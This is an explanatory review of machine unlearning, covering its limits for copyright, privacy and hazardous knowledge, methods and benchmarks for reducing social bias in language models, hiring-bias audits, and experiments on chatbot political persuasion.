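Suppressing a model's output does not remove the training data's influence on the model. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, sometimes produced code nearly identical to other people's published code. *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?* (Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, 2025) describes how GitHub responded with a filter that blocks exact matches. The company did not retrain the model, which kept the patterns it had learned from that code. The filter therefore does little for a programmer who objects to their code being used for training.

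Removing data does not guarantee that related outputs disappear. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which excluded Disney's own images. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the licensed pictures include personal photographs of the character.

A model is also different from its outputs, which depend partly on the prompt. Suppose a company retrains a model without one patient's records. A user then enters the patient's age and address, and the model infers an illness from what it learned about similar people. The inference may be correct even though the training data contained nothing about that patient.

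Controlling a model's outputs does not control how people use them. Someone who already has most of a recipe for a toxic molecule may need only the details of one ordinary chemical reaction, which a chemistry student might ask for too. Finally, unlearning has side effects. To stop a model from drawing anything too close to Mickey Mouse, a developer may have to make it unlearn other cartoon mice that don't infringe copyright.

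These examples show that unlearning cannot guarantee an outcome, but it may make one more likely. Bogen and colleagues accept that removing data can make similar outputs rarer. The mismatches are more serious for diffuse harms. A model can learn a stereotype from the remaining data, just as CommonCanvas learned to draw Mickey Mouse. A polite, accurate paragraph about tax can become part of a covert campaign if someone sends a thousand versions of it to voters.

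### From single records to capabilities

Barez and colleagues rank what a developer might want to unlearn by how hard it is to trace to particular training examples. The easiest target is a single data point, such as a phone number. General knowledge is harder because many documents may contribute to it. Knowledge whose danger depends on context is harder still. An example is the details of a software flaw, which a security team needs and an attacker can exploit. The hardest targets are capabilities that arise from several basic skills, such as solving complicated problems by combining an understanding of language with reasoning.

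Bogen and colleagues give an example of why tracing gets harder. Suppose the training data include the facts that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday and that Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, though that fact appears nowhere in the data. To prevent the inference, the developer would have to remove one of the two harmless facts. Dangerous chemistry poses the same problem on a much larger scale, because a model could derive formulas for toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, and removing all of that would remove far too much useful knowledge.

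Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use a measure that makes the difficulty more precise. The memorisation score of a training example $i$, with input $x_i$ and correct answer $y_i$, is

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big]-\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{i\})}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

Here $f$ is a trained model, $A(D)$ is the result of training on all the data, and $A(D\setminus\{i\})$ is the result of training on all of it except example $i$. The score is how much training on example $i$ changes the model's chance of getting it right.

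Suppose a person's phone number appears once in the training data. Models trained with that example might complete the number correctly 90 per cent of the time, and models trained without it almost never. The example's score is the difference between these rates, about 0.9, and removing the example solves most of the problem. With a news story about a nurse who is a woman, models might predict the word "she" 80 per cent of the time whether or not they were trained on the story, so its score is about zero. Thousands of similar stories would also score about zero, although together they produce the association between nurses and women.

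Triantafillou and colleagues point out that if a forget set contains only examples that the model has not memorised, removing their influence requires almost no change, because a model retrained without them would behave much like the original. A developer could therefore remove the influence of a few hundred stories about nurses, exactly as the formal definition requires, and leave the model's stereotype of nurses in place.

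Persuasion is a capability, since it draws on explaining, arguing and adapting to a listener. A stereotype can be just as hard to trace, but Barez and colleagues' ranking has no separate category for propensities such as stereotyping.

### Four conditions

Together, these arguments suggest that unlearning can address a harm to the extent that four conditions hold:

- Examples can specify the target.
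- The harm depends on the model having it.
- The developer can separate it from what the model must keep.
- Tests on the model can show whether the unlearning worked.

The table applies them to four cases.

| Target | Can examples specify it? | Does the harm depend on the model having it? | Can the developer separate it? | Can tests on the model show success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's record | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |
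| Pathogen protocol | Mostly | Partly: users may find it elsewhere | Partly: it overlaps with ordinary virology | Partly: through safer stand-in questions |
| Gender stereotype | Partly: through comparisons of many outputs | Partly: the people using the model have biases too | Poorly: it also comes from accurate text | Partly: in the situations tested |
| Election persuasion | Poorly | Partly: it also takes money and an audience | Poorly: teachers and lawyers use the same skills | No: the effect is on voters |

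Even a personal record can be hard to define. If someone asks a company to remove their photographs from a training set, the company has to decide whether to also remove family pictures, or street scenes in which the person is in the background, though these decisions involve a limited number of files.

A pathogen protocol meets the conditions well enough for unlearning to have some effect, as the RMU results showed, though RMU also made the model worse at ordinary virology.

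A model can easily pass a test for a stereotype without having unlearned it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, describe a related problem with a model trained on worked mathematical solutions without permission. After unlearning, it no longer answers the questions from those solutions, but it still solves other hard problems with the methods it learned from them. Unlearning would therefore look successful in a test limited to the original questions. Similarly, a model might stop assuming in a standard test that nurses are women, but still write unequal job references for men and women.

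Election persuasion meets the conditions least well. The arguments a model writes may be true and lawful, and whether they damage an election depends on who sends them, how many people receive them and whether those people know the source. A test could measure how persuasive a model is, but the same persuasiveness could help a charity encourage people to vote. A developer would have to decide how much of it to remove without knowing how much harm that would prevent.

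A developer does not have to define the target perfectly at the first attempt. Barez and colleagues expect developers to revise the definition several times as people discover new ways for a harmful capability to appear. This approach suits a provider who keeps the weights and can update the model.

### Can examples specify a behaviour?

Many researchers regard reducing bias as a proper use of unlearning. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) cites Liu and colleagues, who count debiasing among the main applications of unlearning in language models. *OBLIVIATE* (2025) lists discriminatory and toxic outputs, alongside copyright and privacy, as reasons to use unlearning.

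Such lists are evidence of what researchers want from unlearning, not evidence that it works. The result that *OBLIVIATE* cites for harmful outputs comes from WMDP, which has no questions about discrimination. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* also warns that general unlearning methods cannot balance many social biases at once while preserving the model's abilities.

A better argument is that examples can specify behaviours as well as facts. A model trained on a thousand polite replies becomes more polite in situations those replies didn't cover. So it might also unlearn rudeness from a thousand rude examples, even though nobody can list every possible rude reply.

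Triantafillou and colleagues build a definition on this parallel. They use "untraining" for removing the influence of the particular examples in the forget set, and "unlearning" for removing the whole behaviour that those examples represent. Let $S$ be the forget set and $S^{\text{full}}$ every training example that shows the behaviour. In their sense, an unlearning method $U$ should give

$$U(A(D);S,D)\;\approx\;A(D\setminus S^{\text{full}}),\qquad S\subseteq S^{\text{full}}$$

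where $\approx$ means that the two sides produce the same distribution of models, or nearly the same. The developer supplies some rude replies, and the method should produce a model like one that never trained on any.

The evidence that methods can generalise in this way is mixed. Triantafillou and colleagues mention work suggesting that unlearning the steps for theft may also make a model unlearn the steps for making a bomb, perhaps because harmful answers have something in common. But they also cite experiments by Goel and colleagues on undoing the effects of corrupted training data. Methods designed for forget sets containing all the corrupted examples failed badly when the set contained only some of them. A developer who wants to reduce bias will always be in the second situation, because they will have only a sample of the biased behaviour.

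The definition also makes sense only if removing a well-defined part of the training data would give a meaningful model for comparison. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude general capabilities such as edge detection (finding the outlines of objects in a picture) because a model may learn them from many kinds of example.

A stereotype is somewhere in between. A model retrained without openly sexist texts might well be less sexist, but accurate reports about nurses would still link them with women. If $S^{\text{full}}$ includes all of these reports, the retrained model would have much less information about nursing, and there is no particular reason to expect it to treat men and women fairly. Perhaps no selection of the existing data would produce the model that people want.

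The standard then has to come from a decision about how the model should behave. Yoon and colleagues call such aims policy-defined, and would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a specified set of data. If the aim is to stop a model from helping people build bombs, somebody has to decide whether to block only step-by-step instructions or also much of chemistry. If a story does not specify a nurse's sex, people may disagree about whether a model should write "she" half the time or as often as real nurses are women. Examples cannot settle that disagreement, though they can express the choice once people have made it.

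This argument does not rule out bias as a target, because it also applies to hazardous knowledge. Yoon and colleagues say that WMDP measures whether a capability is suppressed rather than whether a well-defined part of the training data is deleted. RMU still had a large effect on WMDP scores. So developers can make progress on an aim defined by policy if they can agree on the policy and test for it.

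The reply therefore holds only for behaviours that people can define clearly and measure in realistic situations. A narrow stereotype may qualify, but "bias" as a whole does not, and a gradual effect on public debate fits even less well. Even where the reply holds, it supports the claim that a behaviour can be suppressed more than the claim that it can be removed.

### Do the technical and ethical aims agree?

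Aslam and colleagues argue that it is unclear whether unlearning methods match the moral reasons people give for unlearning. They distinguish three meanings of forgetting. In the strongest, a system never learned the information, or has forgotten it as completely as if it never had. In a weaker sense, it has forgotten the information imperfectly, as happens with approximate unlearning. In the weakest, it still has the information but does not act on it, for example because a filter blocks the answer.

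In one hypothetical case, anonymous forum posts falsely accuse a man called Dorian of fraud. The posts later disappear from the web, but a language model already trained on them repeats the accusations when people ask about him. Approximate unlearning could make the model repeat them less often, but traces might remain, and Dorian presumably wants the accusations gone altogether.

Whether he can fairly demand that depends partly on whether it is possible. It is unreasonable to require a friend to forget an embarrassing evening, because people cannot forget on request. But a developer can, at least in principle, retrain a model, so Aslam and colleagues think a demand for complete forgetting may be legitimate even when meeting it is expensive.

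They support this with the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public weights. For version 2.0, Stability AI removed explicit images from the training data and retrained the model from scratch, but it did not remove the work of artists who had objected to its use. The company could evidently retrain without unwanted material, but chose which objections to act on. Retraining also didn't affect the copies of version 1.5 that continued to circulate.

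Aslam and colleagues recommend that developers state which kind of forgetting they aim for and explain why a stronger kind would not be worthwhile. This rule makes sense for personal data, where stronger forgetting generally gives people more of what they asked for.

Unlearning fits bias less well. Aslam and colleagues list bias mitigation among its goals, but their cases concern identifiable things, such as an accusation, a picture or a piece of code. A woman whose job application a model marks down may have no data in the training set. She wants equal treatment, which a model could give her even if it retained every common stereotype about women. For her, the weakest kind of forgetting may be the right aim, as long as it holds in the situations where employers use the model. If the weights are public, it also has to survive any changes an employer or software supplier makes to the model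 before using it.

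## How well does unlearning reduce social bias?

On the standard tests, unlearning can nearly eliminate a language model's preference for stereotypes with little loss of general ability. But these tests mostly compare the probabilities a model gives to pairs of sentences. There is much less evidence that unlearning makes a model fairer when it ranks job applicants, or that the improvement lasts once someone fine-tunes the model.

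### How paired sentences measure bias

Most of this research uses two sets of English sentences, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Each StereoSet example has a stereotyped sentence, an anti-stereotyped one and a nonsensical one. Yu, Jeoung and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearning Bias in Language Models by Partitioning Gradients*, quote the example "Girls tend to be more soft than boys". The anti-stereotype replaces "soft" with "determined", and the nonsense sentence replaces it with "fish". The stereotype score is the percentage of the $N$ examples in which the model finds the stereotype $s_i$ more likely than the anti-stereotype $a_i$:

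$$\mathrm{SS}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,p(s_i)>p(a_i)\,\big]$$

A score of 50 means that the model has no overall preference for the stereotype. A separate language modelling score (LMS) measures how often the model prefers a sensible sentence to the nonsensical one, and should be close to 100. The benchmark also combines the two:

$$\mathrm{ICAT}=\mathrm{LMS}\times\frac{\min(\mathrm{SS},\,100-\mathrm{SS})}{50}$$

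CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences covering nine kinds of bias, and its ideal score is also 50. StereoSet compares the probabilities of the words that differ between the two sentences, given the words they share. CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities of the shared words, given the words that differ, so the same model can get quite different scores on the two tests.

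A model can score 50 on StereoSet without being fair. ALBERT, a small language model, scored exactly 50 before any attempt to reduce its bias, but its language modelling score was only 57, so it could barely distinguish meaningful sentences from meaningless ones. A model with strong stereotypes about nurses and equally strong reversed ones about engineers could also average 50. The score also doesn't measure how strong each preference is, so 51 per cent against 49 counts the same as 99 against 1.

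Some of the pairs are also flawed. "More soft" is unusual English, which could make the stereotyped sentence less likely for reasons unrelated to stereotypes about girls. Yu and colleagues warn against treating either benchmark as a clear measure of whether bias is gone. Researchers have since revised some of the CrowS-Pairs sentences, and *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) uses the corrected English version.

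### Why unlearning can overshoot

Suppose a model prefers the stereotype in 65 of 100 pairs. A developer puts the stereotyped sentences in the forget set and runs an unlearning method, and the model then prefers the stereotype in only 35. It is now biased in the other direction, just as far from 50 as before. If its language modelling score stayed at 90, its combined score would be 63 both before and after unlearning.

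This can happen because a forget loss only makes the stereotyped sentences less likely. It does not compare them with the alternatives, so it keeps lowering their probability after the two become equally likely. Gradient ascent does this indefinitely. NPO's push fades, but usually long after the model has reached parity. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.3. The two are equal by the time the probability of "he" has halved, but NPO with $\beta=1$ is then still pushing "he" down two-thirds as hard as at the start.

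Different biases also disappear at different points in training. If a model's gender bias is stronger than its racial bias, training until the gender bias is gone may reverse the racial bias.

### Partitioned contrastive gradients

Yu and colleagues tried to change only the weights most responsible for a bias. They worked with masked language models, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, and used 240 pairs of sentences that differ in one pronoun. In one pair, a professor could not attend a talk because "he" or "she" was preparing for the keynote. Nothing else in the sentence indicates the professor's sex, so any preference between the pronouns comes from the model.

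The method, partitioned contrastive gradient unlearning (PCGU), has three steps. It begins by dividing the weights into small groups, about 114,000 of them in BERT, a model with 110 million parameters. It then computes two gradients, which show how to change the weights to make "he" or "she" more likely. If $g_1^i$ and $g_2^i$ are the parts of these gradients that belong to group $i$, their similarity is

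$$\mathrm{sim}_i=\frac{g_1^i\cdot g_2^i}{\|g_1^i\|\,\|g_2^i\|}$$

Groups that handle grammar should respond in much the same way to both pronouns, so their similarity should be high. A low similarity suggests that the group matters for the choice between them. In the last step, the method changes only the $k$ groups with the lowest similarity, moving them to make the favoured pronoun less likely:

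$$\theta^i\leftarrow\theta^i-\alpha\,g_{\text{favoured}}^i$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Yu and colleagues used statistics on news stories, in which about 96 per cent of the surgeons were men, to decide which pronoun was favoured. The table shows the results before and after unlearning.

| Model | StereoSet | Language modelling score | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, cased | 56.9 → 53.4 | 87.3 → 83.7 | 55.1 → 54.8 |
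| BERT, uncased | 51.4 → 49.6 | 77.2 → 76.8 | 60.5 → 59.7 |
| RoBERTa | 62.5 → 57.0 | 91.7 → 83.9 | 59.3 → 58.4 |
| ALBERT | 50.0 → 48.1 | 56.7 → 53.7 | 56.8 → 44.8 |

RoBERTa started with the most bias on StereoSet, and unlearning removed less than half of it. The CrowS-Pairs scores of the first three models barely changed, perhaps because the method trains on a probability similar to the one StereoSet uses. ALBERT's CrowS-Pairs score went from 6.8 points above parity to 5.2 points below it.

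Updating only selected weights protected the models' language modelling ability. When Yu and colleagues updated all of RoBERTa's weights, its StereoSet score fell further, to 54.2, but its language modelling score dropped to 68.3.

They also tried to prevent overshooting by checking at each step which pronoun the model preferred, then making that one less likely and the other more likely. This left RoBERTa at 62.1, almost where it had started.

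### Subtracting a task vector

Another method deliberately makes a copy of the model more biased, then moves the original in the opposite direction. Dige, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning*, fine-tuned copies of several open-weight models on 14,872 biased sentences from StereoSet and from a collection of online comments. The task vector $\tau$ is the difference between the two sets of weights, and the method subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of it from the original:

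$$\tau=\theta_{\text{biased}}-\theta_{\text{original}},\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{original}}-\lambda\,\tau$$

If a weight was 0.50 in the original and 0.60 in the biased copy, then with $\lambda=0.6$ it becomes 0.44. Choosing $\lambda$ takes no further training, so a developer can try several values and measure the results.

The table compares this method with PCGU on LLaMA-2 7B. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

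| Version | CrowS-Pairs | Perplexity | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.7 | 8.79 | 62.0 |
| PCGU | 61.3 | 10.80 | 49.0 |
| Task vector, $\lambda=0.6$ | 58.8 | 8.89 | 61.8 |

The task vector cut the bias score by 11.8 per cent. This understates the improvement, because an unbiased model would score 50, not zero. The distance from 50 fell by nearly half, from 16.7 points to 8.8. With $\lambda=1$ the score fell to about 55, but accuracy on commonsense questions dropped from 59.2 to 52.4 per cent. PCGU did much worse here than on the small models. After PCGU, the model produced strings of letters such as "A A B C A" in longer texts, probably because the researchers had adapted the method to multiple-choice questions.

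The published version of the study, *Can Machine Unlearning Reduce Social Bias in Language Models?* (Dige, Singh and colleagues, 2024), measures bias differently. It compares LLaMA-2's perplexity on Reddit sentences about contrasting groups and reports a $t$-value, which shows how clearly the two sets of perplexities differ. The task vector lowered the $t$-value by 25.5 per cent, from 7.17 to 5.34.

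Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of training a model to prefer one reply to another, did slightly better than the task vector. It lowered the value to 5.17, and commonsense accuracy fell less, to 56.9 per cent compared with 51.1 per cent for the task vector. On this model, unlearning had no clear advantage over ordinary preference training.

PCGU lowered the $t$-value to 1.14 but raised perplexity by 19 per cent. On all three sizes of another model, OPT, it slightly increased the measured bias. The researchers also dropped the sign of the $t$-value, so their results cannot show whether any model became biased in the opposite direction.

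### BiasUnlearn and how it prevents reversal

The strongest results for unlearning bias in larger language models come from BiasUnlearn, which *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* introduced in 2025. It combines three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}+0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

The forget loss applies negative preference optimisation (NPO) to stereotyped sentences, and the retain loss is ordinary training on anti-stereotyped ones. The last term penalises changes in the model's predictions on unrelated text. In most unlearning, the retain loss limits how much the forget loss changes the model. Here both losses shift the model away from stereotypes, so it is more likely to overshoot and favour anti-stereotyped sentences.

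BiasUnlearn guards against this in two ways. It puts a few anti-stereotyped sentences in the forget set, so that some of the updates counteract others. It also checks the stereotype score for each kind of bias during training, and if one falls below 50, it swaps the forget and retain sets for that bias. The model then trains on the stereotypes and unlearns the anti-stereotypes until the score recovers.

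The researchers trained it on one part of StereoSet and tested it on another. The table shows results before and after unlearning, including CrowS-Pairs scores for three kinds of bias.

| Model | StereoSet | Change in language modelling score | CrowS-Pairs, gender | CrowS-Pairs, race | CrowS-Pairs, religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 62.7 → 50.8 | −0.2 | 59.2 → 52.3 | 62.4 → 50.0 | 72.4 → 48.0 |
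| GPT-2 large | 64.3 → 50.6 | −0.3 | 59.2 → 53.0 | 62.2 → 50.0 | 71.4 → 49.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.2 → 49.9 | −1.4 | 63.0 → 51.2 | 54.7 → 47.2 | 69.5 → 51.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.7 → 51.7 | −0.4 | 60.3 → 49.6 | 59.1 → 50.3 | 74.3 → 52.4 |

These scores are much closer to parity than those of the older methods, with little loss of ability. The safeguards seem to keep the score from overshooting parity. After 1,000 steps on GPT-2 large, the full method scored 53.7, compared with 44.7 without the anti-stereotypes in the forget set and 43.1 without the penalty on unrelated text. With DPO, Llama-3-8B's score kept falling during training, so a developer would have to stop at the right moment. BiasEdit, which edits selected weights, lowered the same model's score for stereotypes about professions from 68.4 to 40.3.

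BiasUnlearn's stopping rule depends on the benchmark, though. It checks each kind of bias on only 50 examples, and the standard error of a percentage near 50 on so few is

$$100\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{50}}\approx 7$$

A model with a true score of 50 will therefore often score 43 or 57, and the method may swap the sets for no good reason. The researchers also tested each model on the two benchmarks at different points in training, so the table does not show that any single version did well on both.

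The results on longer text are more informative. GPT-4 judged how often an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B continued a text in a biased way. Unlearning lowered the rate from 50 to 25 per cent for gender, from 42 to 26 per cent for race and from 52 to 30 per cent for religion. In conversations, the rate for gender barely changed, from 22 to 21 per cent. So a model close to parity on paired sentences can still produce a lot of biased text.

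### What a model still needs to know about stereotypes

A model that had lost all knowledge of stereotypes would be worse at helping people avoid them. Suppose an employer asks a model to check a job advert that calls for "digital natives". To flag that the phrase may put off older applicants, the model must have learned that people associate computer skills with youth.

For similar reasons, BiasUnlearn aims to make a neutral word equally likely for different groups, without deleting the association itself. But the experiments do not show that the model can still recognise bias, because it could barely do so before unlearning. When asked whether texts were biased, Llama-3-8B scored 50 per cent before unlearning and 50 or 51 after, which is what guessing would give. When it had to pick the less biased of two texts, it scored between 51 and 58 per cent before unlearning and one or two points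 less afterwards.

Removing every difference between groups also makes a model worse at ordinary language. Yu and colleagues give the example of a missing word before "tied his shoes", where "man" should be more likely than "woman". They compared PCGU with AutoDebias, which looks for the prompts on which a model treats groups most differently and then evens out its answers. AutoDebias reduced the cased BERT model's language modelling score from 87 to 51, close to chance. Yu and colleagues suspect that many of the prompts it found depended on grammar or facts rather than prejudice.

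### Linear concept erasure and its guarantee

Unlike the methods above, linear concept erasure has a mathematical guarantee. It changes a model's activations so that a linear classifier can no longer detect a concept such as gender in them. A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

*LEACE* (2023) proves exactly when this works. Let $X$ be the activations and $Z$ the group a person belongs to. No linear classifier can do better at predicting $Z$ than one that ignores $X$ if and only if every group has the same average activations:

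$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=z]=\mathbb{E}[X]\quad\text{for every group } z$$

The proof in one direction is short. For the usual convex losses, a linear classifier's average loss on a group is at least its loss on that group's average activations. If all groups have the same average activations, the classifier therefore can't achieve a lower loss than it would by giving everyone the same answer.

LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

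$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X])$$

Here $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the direction in which the groups' averages differ, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, there is only one such direction to remove. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting one direction from a generative model's activations, a common way to steer it, is a special case of LEACE when the activations already vary equally in every direction.

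The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and neural networks are not linear. Suppose one activation is always 0 for women, and for men is −1 half the time and +1 the other half. Both groups average 0, so no linear classifier can use it. But standard neural network layers can easily compute the activation's absolute value, which reveals gender perfectly because it is 1 for every man and 0 for every woman.

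Concept scrubbing, which erases the concept again at every layer, blocks linear classifiers at each layer but does not rule out nonlinear computation between layers. The LEACE researchers suspect that no practical method can protect against every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations, unless the developer knows in detail how the data was generated.

They also tested LEACE on short biographies, using BERT's activations to predict each person's profession. Before erasure, the classifier's accuracy for women and men in the same profession typically differed by 19.8 percentage points. Afterwards the gap was 8.4 points, and overall accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the altered activations, the gap rose to 15.8 points, so about two-thirds of the improvement disappeared.

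This is consistent with the theorem. LEACE had made the averages equal for women and men overall, but not within each profession, which is where the gap is measured.

### Fairness standards can conflict

Equal treatment overall and equal treatment within each profession are different standards of fairness, and a model often cannot meet both. Suppose a dataset contains only nurses and surgeons, and 80 per cent of the women but 20 per cent of the men are nurses. A classifier gives each biography a score for how likely the person is to be a nurse. To treat women and men in the same profession alike, it gives all nurses an average score of $m_1$ and all surgeons an average of $m_0$, whatever their sex. The average for all women is then $0.8m_1+0.2m_0$ and for all men $0.2m_1+0.8m_0$, and the difference is

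$$0.6\,(m_1-m_0)$$

This is zero only if nurses and surgeons get the same average score, which makes the score useless for telling the professions apart, or if the classifier scores women and men in the same profession differently.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a general version of this for linear erasure. When a sensitive attribute and the task are associated, no method can erase the attribute both overall and within each task category while keeping any linear signal for the task. They tested this on 85 pairs of facial attributes with four image models. After LEACE, information about the sensitive attribute remained within the task categories in all four models, and audits of the whole population missed more of it when the two attributes were more strongly associated. A version of LEACE that works within each category avoids much of the accuracy loss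 but gives up equality overall.

A forget set does not determine which standard of fairness to use. A developer who has collected a thousand sexist sentences about nurses must still decide whether a hiring tool should invite equal shares of women and men, or invite equally qualified women and men at the same rate. BiasUnlearn uses its own standard, that a neutral word should be equally likely whichever group the context mentions. This seems right for a word like "ambitious", but a model that applied it to "breast cancer" would give wrong medical information.

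### Do the gains reach other groups and languages?

Unlearning one bias sometimes reduces others, but not reliably. Dige and colleagues found that the task vector lowered LLaMA-2's CrowS-Pairs score for age from 74.7 to 68.1, although the training data had no category for age. On OPT-2.7B, however, the score for disability rose from 72.3 to 75.4. On OPT-1.3B, the score for nationality fell from 60.2 to 48.6, slightly below parity, while the score for gender fell only from 68.1 to 65.9. A larger $\lambda$ would have reduced the gender bias further but might have pushed the nationality score further below parity.

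Yu and colleagues trained PCGU only on gender and professions, but also measured bias about race and religion. RoBERTa's scores for religion ranged from 35 to 75 afterwards. The researchers thought some weights might affect several kinds of bias, but could not rule out noise.

The benchmarks omit many countries, ethnic groups and religions. Results on one model may also not carry over to another. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) found that the existing debiasing methods it used for comparison had little effect on Llama-3.1 and made some biases worse.

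All three unlearning methods used English data. In Spanish, changing a doctor's sex can change the article, the noun and any adjectives, so swapping one pronoun is not enough to make a pair. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) tested models that match candidates to jobs, and found that in languages with grammatical gender, a change of gender affected some models' results much more than those of other models of similar size. Researchers could at least test unlearned models in other languages with a multilingual extension of CrowS-Pairs.

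### Do the gains reach hiring decisions?

None of the three unlearning studies tested models on job applications. Audits of ordinary models suggest what such a test would have to cover and show that overshooting also happens in hiring decisions.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of applications that were identical except for distinctively Black or White names. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, invited only the White candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. This gap of 2.1 percentage points is somewhat larger than the 1.6 points in an earlier field experiment with American employers. Every later model had either no significant gap or one in favour of Black candidates, up to 3.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The gap between men and women reversed in a similar way, and Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 points.

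Gao and colleagues suspect that these models' ordinary safety training caused the reversal, but nobody knows for certain. They note that GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender, so overshooting is not inevitable.

The audit also shows how much a bias score depends on the measure. GPT-3.5-turbo treated both candidates the same in about 94 per cent of pairs and favoured the White candidate in 68 per cent of the rest. A test like StereoSet, which makes a model prefer one sentence in every pair, cannot measure how often a preference is strong enough to change a decision.

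Small changes to the hiring task can also bring bias back. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that adding details about a company's culture, or telling the model to be selective, produced race and gender biases of up to 12 per cent in models that had looked fair in simpler tests. Removing names may not be enough to prevent bias. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised CVs that still contained subtle social and cultural clues. Some models showed only small gaps between groups when scoring candidates for a shortlist, but were still far from the ideal result because a slight difference in score can decide who gets the top mark and makes the list.

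*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) tested the recruitment model JEV on 572 English CVs and found small biases linked to names. The paper still advises employers to run their own audits on real applicants and repeat them after each update. An unlearned model used in hiring would need the same checks, because its StereoSet score is weak evidence of how it would behave there.

### Does the improvement survive fine-tuning?

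Nobody has properly tested this for the three unlearning methods. BiasUnlearn came closest. It unlearned bias in the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, then added the same weight changes to the instruction-tuned versions. Llama's StereoSet score fell from 66.0 to 50.8 and Mistral's from 65.2 to 53.6. The paper concludes that any model fine-tuned from an unbiased base model will be essentially unbiased too.

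This experiment shows that a developer can reuse the weight changes on a related model, which is useful. It does not show that the changes last through fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning came before the unlearning. To test that, the researchers would have had to unlearn the bias first, then fine-tune the model and measure the bias again. Unlearned hazardous knowledge often returned in tests of that kind, even when the fine-tuning data were harmless. Bias might return for the same reason, since BiasUnlearn uses NPO and updates the model for only a few hundred steps.

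In the LEACE experiment on biographies, retraining only the final classifier brought back most of the gap between women and men, although the activations it used had not changed.

Fine-tuning can also teach a bias from scratch. If an employer fine-tunes a model on past hiring decisions that favoured men, the model can learn the same bias, even if unlearning had removed it completely.

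## Could unlearning limit AI's effects on elections and public debate?

Unlearning might stop a model from repeating a particular false claim or a known piece of propaganda. It is unlikely to do much about persuasion or the mass production of political content, because both depend on abilities that a model needs for ordinary work. It is also hard to say what examples a developer would use to unlearn most political harms, whereas for a gender stereotype they can write pairs of sentences that differ in one word.

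AI could affect elections and public debate in at least four ways, and each would need a different forget set.

| Route | Example | Possible forget set | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion in conversation | A chatbot talks a voter out of supporting a policy | Persuasive conversations | Teaching and honest debate use the same facts and arguments |
| Mass production | A network of websites turns news reports into propaganda | Examples of propaganda | Each text takes only ordinary writing skill |
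| Political slant | A model praises a government more in one language than in another | State media, or text from one side | People disagree about what a neutral answer would be |
| Lost trust and concentrated control | Most voters get political information from a few companies' chatbots | None | The harm depends on how people and companies behave |

### How persuasive are chatbots?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a given position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group gave ratings without having a persuasive conversation.

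The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points. Conversations with two models were 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at first.

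Effects on support for presidential candidates were smaller. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. According to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, this moved support by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland. The effect was more than ten points in Massachusetts, where the subject was a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, perhaps because fewer people had firm views about the measure.

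Newer models were also more persuasive than campaign advertisements. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. In one experiment, a chatbot or a video advertisement argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The chatbots raised the share of people who agreed by 20.3 percentage points and the advertisement by 13.5. The difference may partly reflect how long people spent on the subject, since the advertisement lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words to each participant.

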